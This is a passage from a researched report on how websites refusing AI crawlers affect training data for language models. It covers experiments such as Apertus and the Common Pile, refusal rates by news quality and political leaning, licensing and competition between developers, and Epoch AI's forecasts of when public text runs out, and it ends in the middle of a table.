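These gains are not much larger than random variation. Adding the maths and science sites raised the score on the public-health and science claims by 1.1 points, which the team attributes to chance. The nine medical sites also supplied about 10 billion tokens, ten times as many as the news sites, so medicine may stand out partly because more medical text was restored. A real loss in medicine is plausible because a few specialised publishers hold much of the good material, but this experiment provides only moderate evidence of one.

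### Why a large model might lose more

Fan and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for larger models, which memorise more of their training text and do so faster. A large model could learn a detail from a single article that a small model would forget, so leaving out that article could reduce the large model's knowledge more.

The small models had learned little that helped them with the *New York Times* questions. They scored between 27% and 29%, when guessing at random among the four answers would score about 25%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 89.8% on the same questions without seeing the articles. Some of that may be good guessing, but the test can clearly detect knowledge that a model with 1.5 billion parameters lacks. The team also could not reliably test maths and science reasoning in models this small.

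The experiment also held the amount of training text constant. FineWeb-Edu still had 4.5 trillion tokens after filtering, and the main comparison used 100 billion, about 2% of them. The experiment therefore tested whether the mix of text had become worse. A developer that already uses nearly all the good text it can find would also lose volume, and the experiment didn't measure how much that would matter.

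### Apertus, a large model that respects refusals

The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre used the same filter at a much larger scale to train Apertus, which they released in September 2025. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. About 40% of the training text is in languages other than English.

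The team checked the robots.txt files of the million English and the million non-English domains that supplied the most text. It kept sites without a readable file.

*Apertus* compares its models, before any chatbot training, with models of similar size from Meta (Llama), Alibaba (Qwen) and the Allen Institute (OLMo). The figures are average scores, with MMLU also shown separately.

| Model | Language understanding | Factual knowledge | MMLU |
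|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8% | 56.9% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4% | 53.2% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4% | 58.6% | 71.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0% | 51.6% | 60.5% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 58.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 66.7% | 75.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8% | 72.5% | 83.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7% | 62.0% | 71.9% |

The smaller Apertus model is competitive with Llama and OLMo. The larger one matches Llama on language understanding but scores well below it on factual knowledge, and well below even an OLMo model less than half its size. Moving from the small model to the large one raised factual knowledge scores by 2 points for Apertus and by more than 13 for both Llama and Qwen.

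This is what we would expect if refusals hurt large models more, but Apertus differs from its rivals in other ways too. Its developers used a training method that hides about 2% of tokens from the learning process to stop the model from reciting its sources. They also gave far more of the training to small languages than most developers do. That choice helped on some tests, and the 70B model had the highest score of any compared on XCOPA, a test of everyday reasoning in several languages. Nobody has trained an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data, so the effect of the refusals can't be separated from the effects of these other differences. I doubt that losing 8% of the English text explains most of a ten-point gap on MMLU.

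Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus was downloaded more than four million times in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness. Its successor, Apertus 1.5, adds reasoning, longer context and input other than text. The developers still respect opt-outs, according to the project's website, *Apertus*.

### Using only text that anyone may reuse

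A stricter approach is to leave out everything whose owner has not given permission. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 8 terabytes of text that is in the public domain or licensed for anyone to reuse for any purpose. Their 30 sources include research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, computer code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos.

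Very little of this is ordinary web text. The team searched 52 Common Crawl archives for pages that mention an open licence. Many pages do so only because they display one openly licensed photograph, so the team checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those where the licence covered all of their content.

A site can license its text for reuse and still refuse AI crawlers, so its inclusion in a dataset can depend on whether the dataset selects by licence or by crawler rules. The Common Pile includes posts from Stack Exchange, the question-and-answer network behind Stack Overflow, because their licence allows reuse. Fan and colleagues had to delete Stack Exchange's pages because the site's robots.txt file refuses AI crawlers.

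Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. They compared the 1-trillion-token model with models of the same size and token budget trained on unlicensed text, including Meta's first Llama. Comma won on more than half of the tests. It did best on academic knowledge and code, and worst on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense.

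The weakness on HellaSwag makes sense because scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports, which are scarce among the patents and court decisions in the Common Pile. A forum thread on adjusting a hub gear is much closer to the missing text. Any one forum's text is easy to replace, but a model trained on hardly any text of this kind does noticeably worse.

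The Common Pile is also small by current standards. For the 2-trillion-token run, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. The resulting model was competitive with Llama 2, but the models it was compared with came from 2023 and 2024. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both Comma models on most tests. The Common Pile shows that openly licensed text can produce a competent small model, but it provides little evidence about large modern ones.

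The Dutch *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) has since set an even stricter rule. It excludes text whose licence requires adaptations to carry the same licence, because a trained model may count as an adaptation. That would rule out Stack Exchange. The corpus also uses only the openly licensed parts of Common Crawl, because European law lets owners refuse in machine-readable forms other than robots.txt, and CCBot may miss those.

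### Which news sites are left

Refusals change the kind of text available as well as the amount, because the sites that refuse are not a random sample of the web. *Is Misinformation More Open?* compares 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites and 9.1% of the misinformation sites refuse AI crawlers. A quarter of the misinformation sites have no robots.txt file, and the rates are about 58% and 7% when every working site is counted.

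The gap has grown quickly. In September 2023, 23% of the reputable sites and 4.6% of the misinformation sites refused an AI crawler.

When the researchers requested pages under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites blocked them at the network level. Under an older label, Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. Hosting companies' default protections may explain why so many misinformation sites block a crawler that their robots.txt files allow. The gap between the two groups in what crawlers can fetch is therefore probably smaller than the robots.txt figures suggest.

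Refusal rates also vary with political leaning. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 58.0% of outlets rated neutral ban GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. They also sorted about 15,200 websites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared their links on Twitter. Of the sites with a mixed audience, 18.5% ban GPTBot, compared with about 7% of sites shared mostly by one party's voters. In September 2022, before GPTBot existed, the two groups banned CCBot at similar rates, 2.6% and 3.0%.

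FineWeb's contents have shifted in the same direction. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of its tokens from sites with one-sided audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0%, while the share from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that refusals caused either change, and partisan sites may have published more.

The size of the political shift is uncertain, because other figures in the same study imply a larger rise. The study's term for the one-sided sites, "hyperpartisan", is also too strong. The word pairs most typical of the left-leaning group include "grants" with "NIH" and "student" with "Yale", which suggests the group contains universities and research bodies whose links Democrats happen to share more.

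The same study found no fall in educational quality. About 9.7% of FineWeb's tokens since 2022 meet the standard for FineWeb-Edu, up from 8.3% before.

### Has the shift changed what models say?

These measurements cover the text that developers can collect, and its effect on a model depends on how they use it. For example, a developer can drop sites known for false stories, or draw more heavily on balanced ones, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti recommend.

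There is much less evidence about the models themselves. In the FineWeb-Edu experiment, the filtered model was easier to fool with altered facts, but the experiment did not test political bias or whether a model repeats popular false stories. *Is Misinformation More Open?* cites a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which 11 leading models gave false information in 28% of their answers to questions involving known false claims. The audit can't show that refusals caused these errors, because it did not compare the models with ones trained on the newspapers that refuse crawlers. The models may also have picked up the claims from pages that chatbots fetched while answering.

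### News that never reached the archive

The compliance experiment is a poor measure of what models lose without recent news. Articles published after a newspaper banned CCBot are missing from both versions of FineWeb-Edu, so the comparison covers only older articles.

Its news questions were old too. One set came from Reuters articles published from 2021 onwards, and another from changes to Wikipedia pages. Those facts had time to spread to other sites before the team trained its models.

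When newspapers refuse AI crawlers, models probably lose more knowledge of local and specialist news than of headline events, though no one seems to have measured this. Hundreds of sites repeat a national election result within hours, so a developer can still collect it from sites that allow crawling. But a local paper's report that the council has cancelled a cycle lane may appear nowhere else.

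### Smaller languages

Platform defaults could affect smaller languages most. Shoptet's default, for example, also covers many Hungarian shops. Lawenda points out that such defaults change how much text in smaller languages remains available for training, but did not measure the effect.

The effect is probably small so far. Shop pages are mostly product descriptions, and a developer loses them only if its software detects the refusal. Shoptet's template uses the Content Signals line, whereas the Apertus filter checked for bans on crawlers. A developer that reused the Apertus filter today would miss most Czech refusals, since 81% of them rely mainly on Content Signals. The filter also would not check shops too small to rank among the top million non-English domains.

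A large site's refusal could matter more in a small language than in English. For English and twenty other well-supplied languages, the Apertus team had enough text to keep only the better pages. For the rest, the supply dropped off so quickly that the team did not filter by quality. A developer who loses English text can replace it with slightly worse English pages, but may have no such reserve in a small language. Apertus lost about 4% of its multilingual text to refusals, but that average over 1,811 languages could hide a much larger loss in one of them.

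## Do the restrictions favour the companies that can pay?

Refusals and licences probably help large AI companies against small ones, but the cost of computing does more to keep newcomers out. Among the large companies, Google gains most, because it owns YouTube and few sites will risk losing search traffic by blocking its search crawler. The clearest losers are universities, non-profits and archives, which can't afford expensive licences and are often blocked along with the AI companies.

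### Why closing the web could favour large companies

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, told the US Copyright Office that licensing even a fraction of the necessary text would be "prohibitive for all but the deepest-pocketed AI developers". The Office quotes the firm in its May 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*.

The argument depends on a licence being a fixed cost. Suppose two companies each pay $60 million a year, the reported price of Google's licence from Reddit, for the same text. The one with 600 million users pays 10 cents per user, while the one with 600,000 pays $100 per user.

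Reddit could charge the smaller company less, since selling the same posts again costs it almost nothing. But a small sale may not bring in enough to justify negotiating it. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) describes another obstacle, which is that buyers need to see a dataset to judge it, but can then copy it. Sellers therefore rely on brokers, who add to the cost.

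Researchers and competition authorities see access to data as one of several barriers for new AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) names datasets and computing power as high barriers for new firms. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports that European competition authorities think established companies could use data, computing, cloud services and distribution to shut out rivals. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) cites INET Economics, which attributes market concentration partly to the scarcity of good training data and partly to the cost of pretraining and competition for staff. These lists don't show how large each barrier is, and refusals by websites are only one part of the data barrier.

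Concentration among the companies that build models is different from concentration in the industries that use them. A bicycle shop can pay a small fee to use a leading model without licensing any text. *AI and the Economy* (2026) calls this the "democratization effect" and weighs it against a "concentration effect", which comes from the fixed costs of building advanced systems. Licences add to those fixed costs, so they mainly affect who can build models.

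### Old copies and Google's crawler

Companies that crawled the web before 2023 still have pages from sites that have since refused them. A company founded today can get some of the same pages free from Common Crawl's archive, so the older companies' advantage is limited to the pages they collected that Common Crawl did not. Outsiders can't measure this advantage, and it doesn't extend to text that a site published after refusing the older companies' crawlers.

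Google is an exception, because most sites that refuse AI crawlers still admit Googlebot. Chowdhury cites Cloudflare's estimate that Google has access to about twice as much information as leading AI companies. The robots.txt bans that Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 imply a smaller gap. Under those bans alone, Google could reach about a third more of the text in C4's head domains than OpenAI could. Cloudflare's estimate may also reflect network-level blocks or Google's greater volume of crawling.

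A site that admits Googlebot can still refuse Gemini training through Google-Extended, and in the UK the CMA now requires Google to let publishers refuse fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) too. Google's advantage is harder to remove in AI search, where a site that opts out may lose readers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* that in July 2026 the European Commission asked publishers whether they planned to use Google's opt-out and what would persuade them to.

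### Platforms and private conversations

Google can train its models on YouTube videos, but YouTube's policies bar rival developers from doing so. When the European Commission opened a competition investigation in December 2025, it said that anyone who uploads a video must let Google use it for purposes that include training generative models, and that Google doesn't pay uploaders for their content.

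The Commission has not yet established that any of this breaks the law. Teresa Ribera, who oversees EU competition policy, told DW and other outlets that investigators were examining whether Google had put rival model developers at a disadvantage. Google replied that the complaint "risks stifling innovation in a market that is more competitive than ever", according to Fortune's *Google illegally scraped the web to fix its AI problems* (2025).

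Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and xAI shares an owner with the social network X. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe an implicit exchange on such platforms, where people get a free service and the platform's terms give it rights over what they post. Reddit sells its users' posts to AI developers. Meta is both a platform and a developer, so it can use its own users' posts and has less reason to sell them to a competitor.

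But owning a platform has not been enough to produce the best models. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI owns a large social network. Platform data may matter more for video, since no other site has a collection like YouTube's.

Private conversations could also give the owner of a popular chatbot a growing lead, since more users supply more material for improving it. This advantage does not seem decisive, because OpenAI has not pulled away from its rivals despite having far more users. In *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta records OpenAI's own estimate that ChatGPT had about 85% of the US market in December 2024, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini and 3% for Claude. Two years later, Google and Anthropic compete with OpenAI to build the best model. Conversations may still give OpenAI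 an edge in learning what people want and which answers fail.

### Exclusive licences

An exclusive licence could shut out rivals however much they were willing to pay. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mapped 78 training-data deals and found that most licences were non-exclusive. They cite News Corp's deal with OpenAI as one where exclusivity raised the price, although News Corp later licensed its articles to Meta too.

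Sellers have a good reason to avoid exclusive deals. If three developers would each pay $20 million for a newspaper's archive, a single buyer must offer more than $60 million for exclusive access. That makes sense only if keeping the archive from its two rivals is worth more than $40 million to the buyer.

A dominant company may decide that exclusive deals are worth paying for. Google paid billions of dollars to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, and Judge Amit Mehta found that those exclusive agreements had denied rivals the user queries they needed to compete. No AI developer appears to have made comparable deals for training text. A publisher can still become dependent on one buyer without an exclusive licence. OpenAI pays News Corp partly in credits for OpenAI's models, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas warn that a publisher that builds its systems around those models will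 find it costly to switch.

### Where the argument is weaker

The first wave of refusals affected the best-known companies most. In the 2024 audit, bans on Cohere, a much smaller developer than OpenAI, covered less than a fifth as much text in C4's head domains as bans on OpenAI did. Longpre and colleagues conclude that such gaps tend to help lesser-known developers. This advantage has probably shrunk as publishers adopted longer blocklists, and a little-known start-up is unlikely to be on a list of approved crawlers.

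Fan and colleagues found that a small model loses little general knowledge when it is trained without text from sites that refuse AI crawlers, so a newcomer who builds one without any licences may be at only a slight disadvantage.

For the largest developers, licence fees are tiny compared with the cost of computing. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the largest total reported for a single publisher's licence, is worth more than $250 million over five years, or about 0.03% of Anthropic's commitments. Even licensing all of FineWeb, at the rate implied by Reddit's deal with Google, would cost about $900 million a year, or 0.1% of those commitments.

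This conclusion depends on courts and sellers not settling on a price like the one in Anthropic's settlement with authors. At that rate, FineWeb would cost $360 billion, or 40% of the commitments. The comparison also describes a very large company. A start-up with a total budget of $100 million would spend more than half of it on one year of Reddit's posts. Licence fees are thus unlikely to decide which company leads, but they could stop a small developer from training a modest model on good, current text. But the Copyright Office notes that smaller companies may spend more on computing than on licensing.

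Chinese developers' progress is further evidence against a strong data barrier. The best models with downloadable weights are Chinese and only some months behind the strongest American ones, yet none of the main reported licences has a Chinese buyer. These companies may have obtained some of the missing knowledge by training on text that stronger models wrote. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) summarises an argument by the legal scholars Gal and Lynskey that synthetic data (data produced by AI models) lets companies with small collections compete with established ones. A developer that trains on the output of another company's model still depends on someone who had the original text.

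Open corpora such as FineWeb also limit what sellers can charge, since developers can use free text instead. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call these public collections a "competitive floor". This limit on prices weakens as more sites ban CCBot.

### Companies that ignore refusals

Refusals may favour companies that ignore them over companies that can pay. Suppose two start-ups have the same money and computing power, but only one obeys robots.txt. The other gets more text at no extra charge. This can happen in practice. ByteDance's crawler fetched pages that a test site had disallowed, while the university team behind Apertus left out sites that refused.

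Chowdhury describes another case, from August 2025, in which Cloudflare reported that Perplexity had used undeclared names and changed networks to fetch pages from sites that disallowed its declared crawler. Chowdhury treats the incident as disputed, but it shows why a site owner can't count on a crawler to identify itself.

Network-level blocks and the risk of a lawsuit both reduce the benefit of ignoring a site's refusal to be crawled, but they work unevenly. The EU's Code of Practice binds only its signatories, and a site owner with little money is unlikely to sue a company in another country.

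### Universities, non-profits and archives

Refusals create a different problem for universities. A national supercomputing centre may give a university team the computing power for a large model, as one did for Apertus, but the team can't spend $60 million a year on forum posts. It would also struggle to defend a long lawsuit over whether its copying was legal. Free text therefore matters more to such a team than to OpenAI.

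Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, and site owners treat its crawler, CCBot, much like a commercial one. Among the sites in the 2024 audit that restricted at least one of the other organisations studied, 83.4% also restricted Common Crawl, and 32.3% restricted the Internet Archive. News publishers now ban CCBot slightly more often than GPTBot. They have a reason to ban it, since AI companies could otherwise get their articles through Common Crawl.

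Researchers in many other fields use the archive too. Longpre and colleagues cite a count of more than 10,000 research articles that refer to Common Crawl. They also found that sites whose terms prohibit only commercial use often have robots.txt files that also block academic crawlers. The owners probably didn't mean to exclude researchers, but robots.txt gives them no way to make a general exception for research.

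Blocking the Internet Archive also keeps evidence from being preserved. The 2024 audit and Zhao and Berman's study of news sites both depended on archived robots.txt files. If a site blocks the archive, nobody may be able to establish later what its rules were or what a news article on it originally said. This is a greater problem for historians who need a particular page than for AI developers, who can sometimes use another article on the same subject.

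### Which remedies would help whom?

Collective licensing would help small publishers, and it could help small developers if their fees rise with their revenue. The music-rights organisation ASCAP told the U.S. Copyright Office that licensing need not be an insurmountable obstacle for small companies. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights, suggested that developers share revenue with rights holders instead of paying in advance. The Copyright Office agrees that such terms may suit newcomers, but says the deals made so far don't show that voluntary licensing can work at the scale AI training needs.

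A collective would also give sellers more bargaining power. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which creators own strong rights but face a powerful AI company. Suppose a magazine can write ten articles, and the first costs $100, the second $200, and so on up to $1,000 for the tenth. Each is worth $1,000 to the AI company, which has to offer the same price for every article. At $900 it would get nine articles and make a $900 profit. At $500 it would get five and make $2,500, so it offers $500, and the magazine doesn't write four articles that would have been worth more than they cost.

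In the model, the most original creators lose the most, because the AI company prefers representative text. Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that negotiates for all creators and divides the payment according to each one's contribution. They acknowledge that the model assumes full information, and no real intermediary knows exactly what each article adds. The money also may not reach writers. Of 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only seven paid the people who created the material.

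**A statutory licence with payment** would let any developer use published text for a price set by law. Newcomers would gain most, since they would no longer need to negotiate or get onto an approved list. Owners who object to AI training would lose the right to refuse. A flat fee per token would favour large companies, whereas with a fee of 2% of revenue, a start-up earning $5 million would pay $100,000. The Copyright Office saw no need for Congress to create such a licence and expected voluntary collective schemes to be adequate, according to HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025).

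A French press association has made a narrower demand, asking the country's competition authority to make Google pay publishers for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). This would help French publishers without adding to start-ups' costs, but it would not give start-ups any new text.

Research exceptions would help universities and libraries more than companies. The EU already has one, but it covers only works the researcher can lawfully access, and it doesn't require sites to serve pages to CCBot. Singapore's exception lets people share copies to check results or collaborate on research. In the United States, the Copyright Office thinks non-commercial research is likely to be fair use if the outputs can't reproduce parts of the works.

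An exception has to stop companies from using a non-profit as a cheap supplier. The Copyright Office would look at how someone uses the text, whatever kind of organisation they belong to. Chowdhury's proposed access file similarly lists training, research and archiving as separate purposes, so a newspaper could charge for training and admit archives free. But the file can't control what happens to a page afterwards, so companies could still get the newspaper's pages, without paying it, from an archive that lets everyone download its copies.

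**Orders to share Google's data** would help rival search engines and chatbots. Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and user data. He declined to give publishers more choice over how Google uses their pages, because that was unrelated to its illegal conduct. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that rivals will get a single snapshot of the index data. The snapshot may show them pages they didn't know existed, but they would still have to fetch those pages from sites that may refuse them.

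The EU has ordered Google to share search data with competitors from January 2027, according to Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026). Chatbot companies also qualify and will receive daily records for five years at cost-based prices, according to Rijo's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026). These records can help a chatbot find the right page, but they don't include the articles that publishers have withheld.

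Public corpora would help the widest group: universities, start-ups and developers working in smaller languages. Governments could fund the collection of openly licensed text and buy licences that cover every developer. The Common Pile shows that openly licensed text can produce a competent small model, though there is too little of it for a large one. A licence covering every developer would cost more than an ordinary one, because a newspaper that sells its archive to everyone at once has no later buyers.

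## When will public text run out, and how much sooner if sites refuse?

The best-known forecast comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) forecasts that the largest training runs will use all the usable public text between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. The training sets that developers have disclosed since the revision suggest a slightly later date. Refusals would bring that date forward by one to eight months, depending on how much text they cover.

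Public text runs out when a developer has trained a model on every usable page. The developer can train its next model on the same pages, but it can't add more public text, which a larger model needs to make efficient use of its computing budget.

### Counting the text on the web

Villalobos and colleagues start with the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list. They estimate its size by multiplication:

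tokens = pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

Google doesn't say how many pages it indexes, so the team estimated the number from how often words appear. If the word "derailleur" appeared on one page in 100,000 in RefinedWeb and Google reported 2.5 million results for it, Google's index would hold about 250 billion pages. The team did this with 100 words, from common to rare, and the median estimate was 250 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

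The average page in Common Crawl's archive has about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At about four bytes per token, that makes 1,750 tokens a page and about 440 trillion in all. The published figure is 510 trillion because it comes from a simulation that draws each factor from a range of plausible values. The result could be anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Other estimates are consistent with a range that wide. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl's archive, which holds part of the indexed web, has 130 trillion tokens, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) says it probably has more than 100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues also estimate that internet users have uploaded 3,100 trillion tokens in total, which is an upper limit because it includes closed platforms such as Facebook.

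The forecast also allows for the stock to grow by between 0% and 10% a year. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, even though the number of internet users rises every year. One explanation is that old pages vanish nearly as fast as new ones appear, since studies find that between 2% and 16% of links break each year.

Human writing may not be growing even if the web grows at the top of that range. About 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, according to Visokay and colleagues, and their trend implies about 16% a year earlier. So of every 100 pages in August 2025, about 84 had no AI text. If the web grew by 10% over the year, those 100 pages would become 110, and with 24% containing AI text, about 84 would still have none.

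By the same arithmetic, the forecast date with no growth is only about half a year earlier than with 10% growth.

### From raw text to effective stock

Developers throw away most of the text they crawl. Villalobos and colleagues assume that developers can train on 10% to 40% of the web's deduplicated text without making their models noticeably worse. This assumption is based partly on an experiment in which a model did best when its developers dropped half of the deduplicated text.

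Developers can also train on the same text more than once, though each pass teaches a model less than the one before. Muennighoff and colleagues, whose 2023 experiments the forecast relies on, estimated that repetition could at most match training on 3 to 15 times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper figure to 5, because reaching 15 would take a very large number of passes and developers usually make one to four.

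If removing poor text leaves 20% of 510 trillion raw tokens, and repeated training triples their value, the effective stock of public text is about 300 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues give this estimate a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. About 100 trillion of the 300 trillion are different tokens, and the rest is the added value of training on them repeatedly.

### How fast training sets grow

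The team estimated demand in two ways. The simpler method extends the past trend. Across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training sets grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, or 0.38 orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten). The largest sets in 2024 held roughly 10 trillion tokens.

The other method starts from computing power. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' efficient recipe of 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens D is

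D = √(20/6 × C)

where C is the number of operations in the largest training run. The team took its forecast of C from earlier work on AI companies' computing budgets. The two methods agree closely until about 2030. After that the second one slows, because electricity, chip production and money limit how fast computing budgets can grow. The final forecast gives each method equal weight.

On the simple trend of 2.4 times a year, a developer starting with 10 trillion tokens in spring 2024 would reach 300 trillion in 3.9 years, in spring 2028. The full model also has a median of 2028, with an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens by then. A training run on all of it would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations.

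Many developers save on running costs by "overtraining", or training a smaller model on more text than the efficient recipe calls for. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, about eleven times the efficient ratio.

For a fixed computing budget, the amount of text needed rises with the square root of the overtraining. Training with five times as many tokens per parameter therefore takes about 2.2 times as much text. If training sets keep growing 2.4 times a year, they would use up the available text almost a year sooner, which is why Villalobos and colleagues give 2027 as the date for fivefold overtraining. For hundredfold overtraining, which takes ten times as much text, they give 2025. They note that developers overtrain their largest models less, because of the cost, so the hundredfold case is extreme.

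Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (August 2024) reached a similar date with a simpler calculation. It compared 500 trillion raw tokens with the 15 trillion in the largest known training sets. Using about 30 times as much text efficiently would also require 30 times as many parameters, and so 900 times the computing power. With the computing power used for training growing fourfold a year, that would take about five years, until 2029. The calculation leaves out adjustments for poor-quality text and for training on the same text more than once, which partly cancel each other out.

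### The forecast that has already failed

Epoch AI's first forecast gave a much earlier date. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) predicted that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. Their median estimate was early or mid-2024, depending on how they projected demand. They expected lower-quality text to last until sometime between 2030 and 2050.

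The 2022 forecast defined high-quality text as an even mix of scraped web pages and curated collections such as books and scientific papers, about 10 trillion tokens in total. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text can train a better model than curated collections, so the team multiplied its estimate by five. It then multiplied the estimate by another two to five because models can train on the same text more than once. The projected date for running out moved from 2024 to 2028 almost entirely because of this larger estimate of supply, since demand kept growing much as the team had expected.

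Developers passed 10 trillion tokens in 2024, when Llama 3 used 15 trillion, and their models kept improving. The error is a reason to treat the 2028 date with caution, because the date could move again if the definition of usable text changes. The direction is hard to guess. Better filters might make more pages usable, but the spread of AI-written text might leave developers with fewer pages they want to keep.

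In 2022 the team estimated only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of AI training by 2040.

### Have training sets kept to the trend?

If training sets grew 2.4 times a year from 10 trillion tokens in spring 2024, they would reach about 58 trillion in spring 2026. The table compares that trend with the sizes developers have disclosed. Figures up to August 2025 come from Epoch AI's public list of training-set sizes, and later ones come from Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, ForkLog, *Motif 3* (2026) and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).

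| Model | Released | Training tokens (trillions) | Trend at that date (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 | 18 |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 | 24 |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 | 24 |
| GLM-4.5 | August 2025 | 23 | 32 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | More than 32 | 58 |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 | 77 |
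| Instella-MoE | September 2026 | 7.1 | 83 |

Until spring 2025 the largest disclosed training sets were ahead of the trend. Since then they have stopped growing, and DeepSeek-V4 used little more than half of what the trend implies. The last two rows are weaker evidence about the limit because neither model comes from one of the largest developers. Token counts also aren't strictly comparable. Motif 3's developers used a tokenizer that packs more text into each token, and they report that their 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the tokenizers they compared.

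Epoch AI's list has one outlier, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It is listed at 150 trillion tokens, while a smaller model OpenAI released the same day is listed at 23 trillion. The larger figure is probably an estimate based on the computing power used, so it is weak evidence that anyone has come close to the limit.

A bigger gap is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rarely publish the size of their training sets, so the comparison covers mostly Chinese and openly released models. The largest sets in use could be following the trend without outsiders knowing.

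The leading companies may also have slowed down, at least for a while. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies ran short of the chips that a much larger pretraining run would need. They also found more efficient ways to turn computing power into better performance. By the formula above, an efficient run on 58 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁷ operations. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of that size would occupy at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work.

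The chip shortage is now a weaker explanation for the slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Transformer called the slowdown a pause, and the leading companies have had the means to end it.

If training sets resumed growing 2.4-fold a year from DeepSeek-V4's 32 trillion tokens, they would reach 300 trillion in late 2028, about eight months later than the same calculation gave from the 2024 starting point. If the largest sets stay near 32 trillion, public text won't run out in the forecast's sense. The date therefore depends more on whether companies want larger training sets than on how much text exists.

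Epoch AI's latest forecast appears to be *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025. It estimates that there are 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens of public human text and that training sets grow 2.7 times a year. It concludes that the largest training runs could use all of that text before 2030, or sooner if developers overtrain heavily. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the same work, says there is enough text for training sets to keep growing until at least 2027. Google DeepMind commissioned the work and has an interest in the conclusion that data won't hold AI back, but the estimate of the amount of text covers the same range as the year before.

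Its estimates of past growth range from 2.4 times a year in the 2024 forecast to 2.7 in the 2025 report and 3.7 on the page that lists training sets. At 3.7 times a year, the trend would have reached about 137 trillion tokens by spring 2026, over four times the size of DeepSeek-V4's training set. The lowest estimate fits the recent disclosures best, but it is still too high.

### Adding refusals to the forecast

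Villalobos and colleagues leave refusals out of their model and treat every page on the indexed web as available. The calculation below uses the same growth rate but is not Epoch AI's.

Suppose refusals remove 28% of an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, leaving 216 trillion. Training sets would then reach the limit at 216 trillion instead of 300 trillion. The date moves forward by the time that training sets take to grow from one figure to the other, which is four and a half months at 2.4 times a year. In general, if refusals remove a share f of the stock, the date moves forward by

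−log₁₀(1 − f) / 0.38 years.

The formula no longer depends on the size of the stock, so losing 28% of the usable tokens makes public text run out four and a half months sooner whether the web holds 100 trillion of them or 1,000 trillion.

The shares in this table are measurements of refusal described earlier, each of which covers a different body of text.

| Share lost | What the share measures | Date moves forward by |
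|---|---|---|
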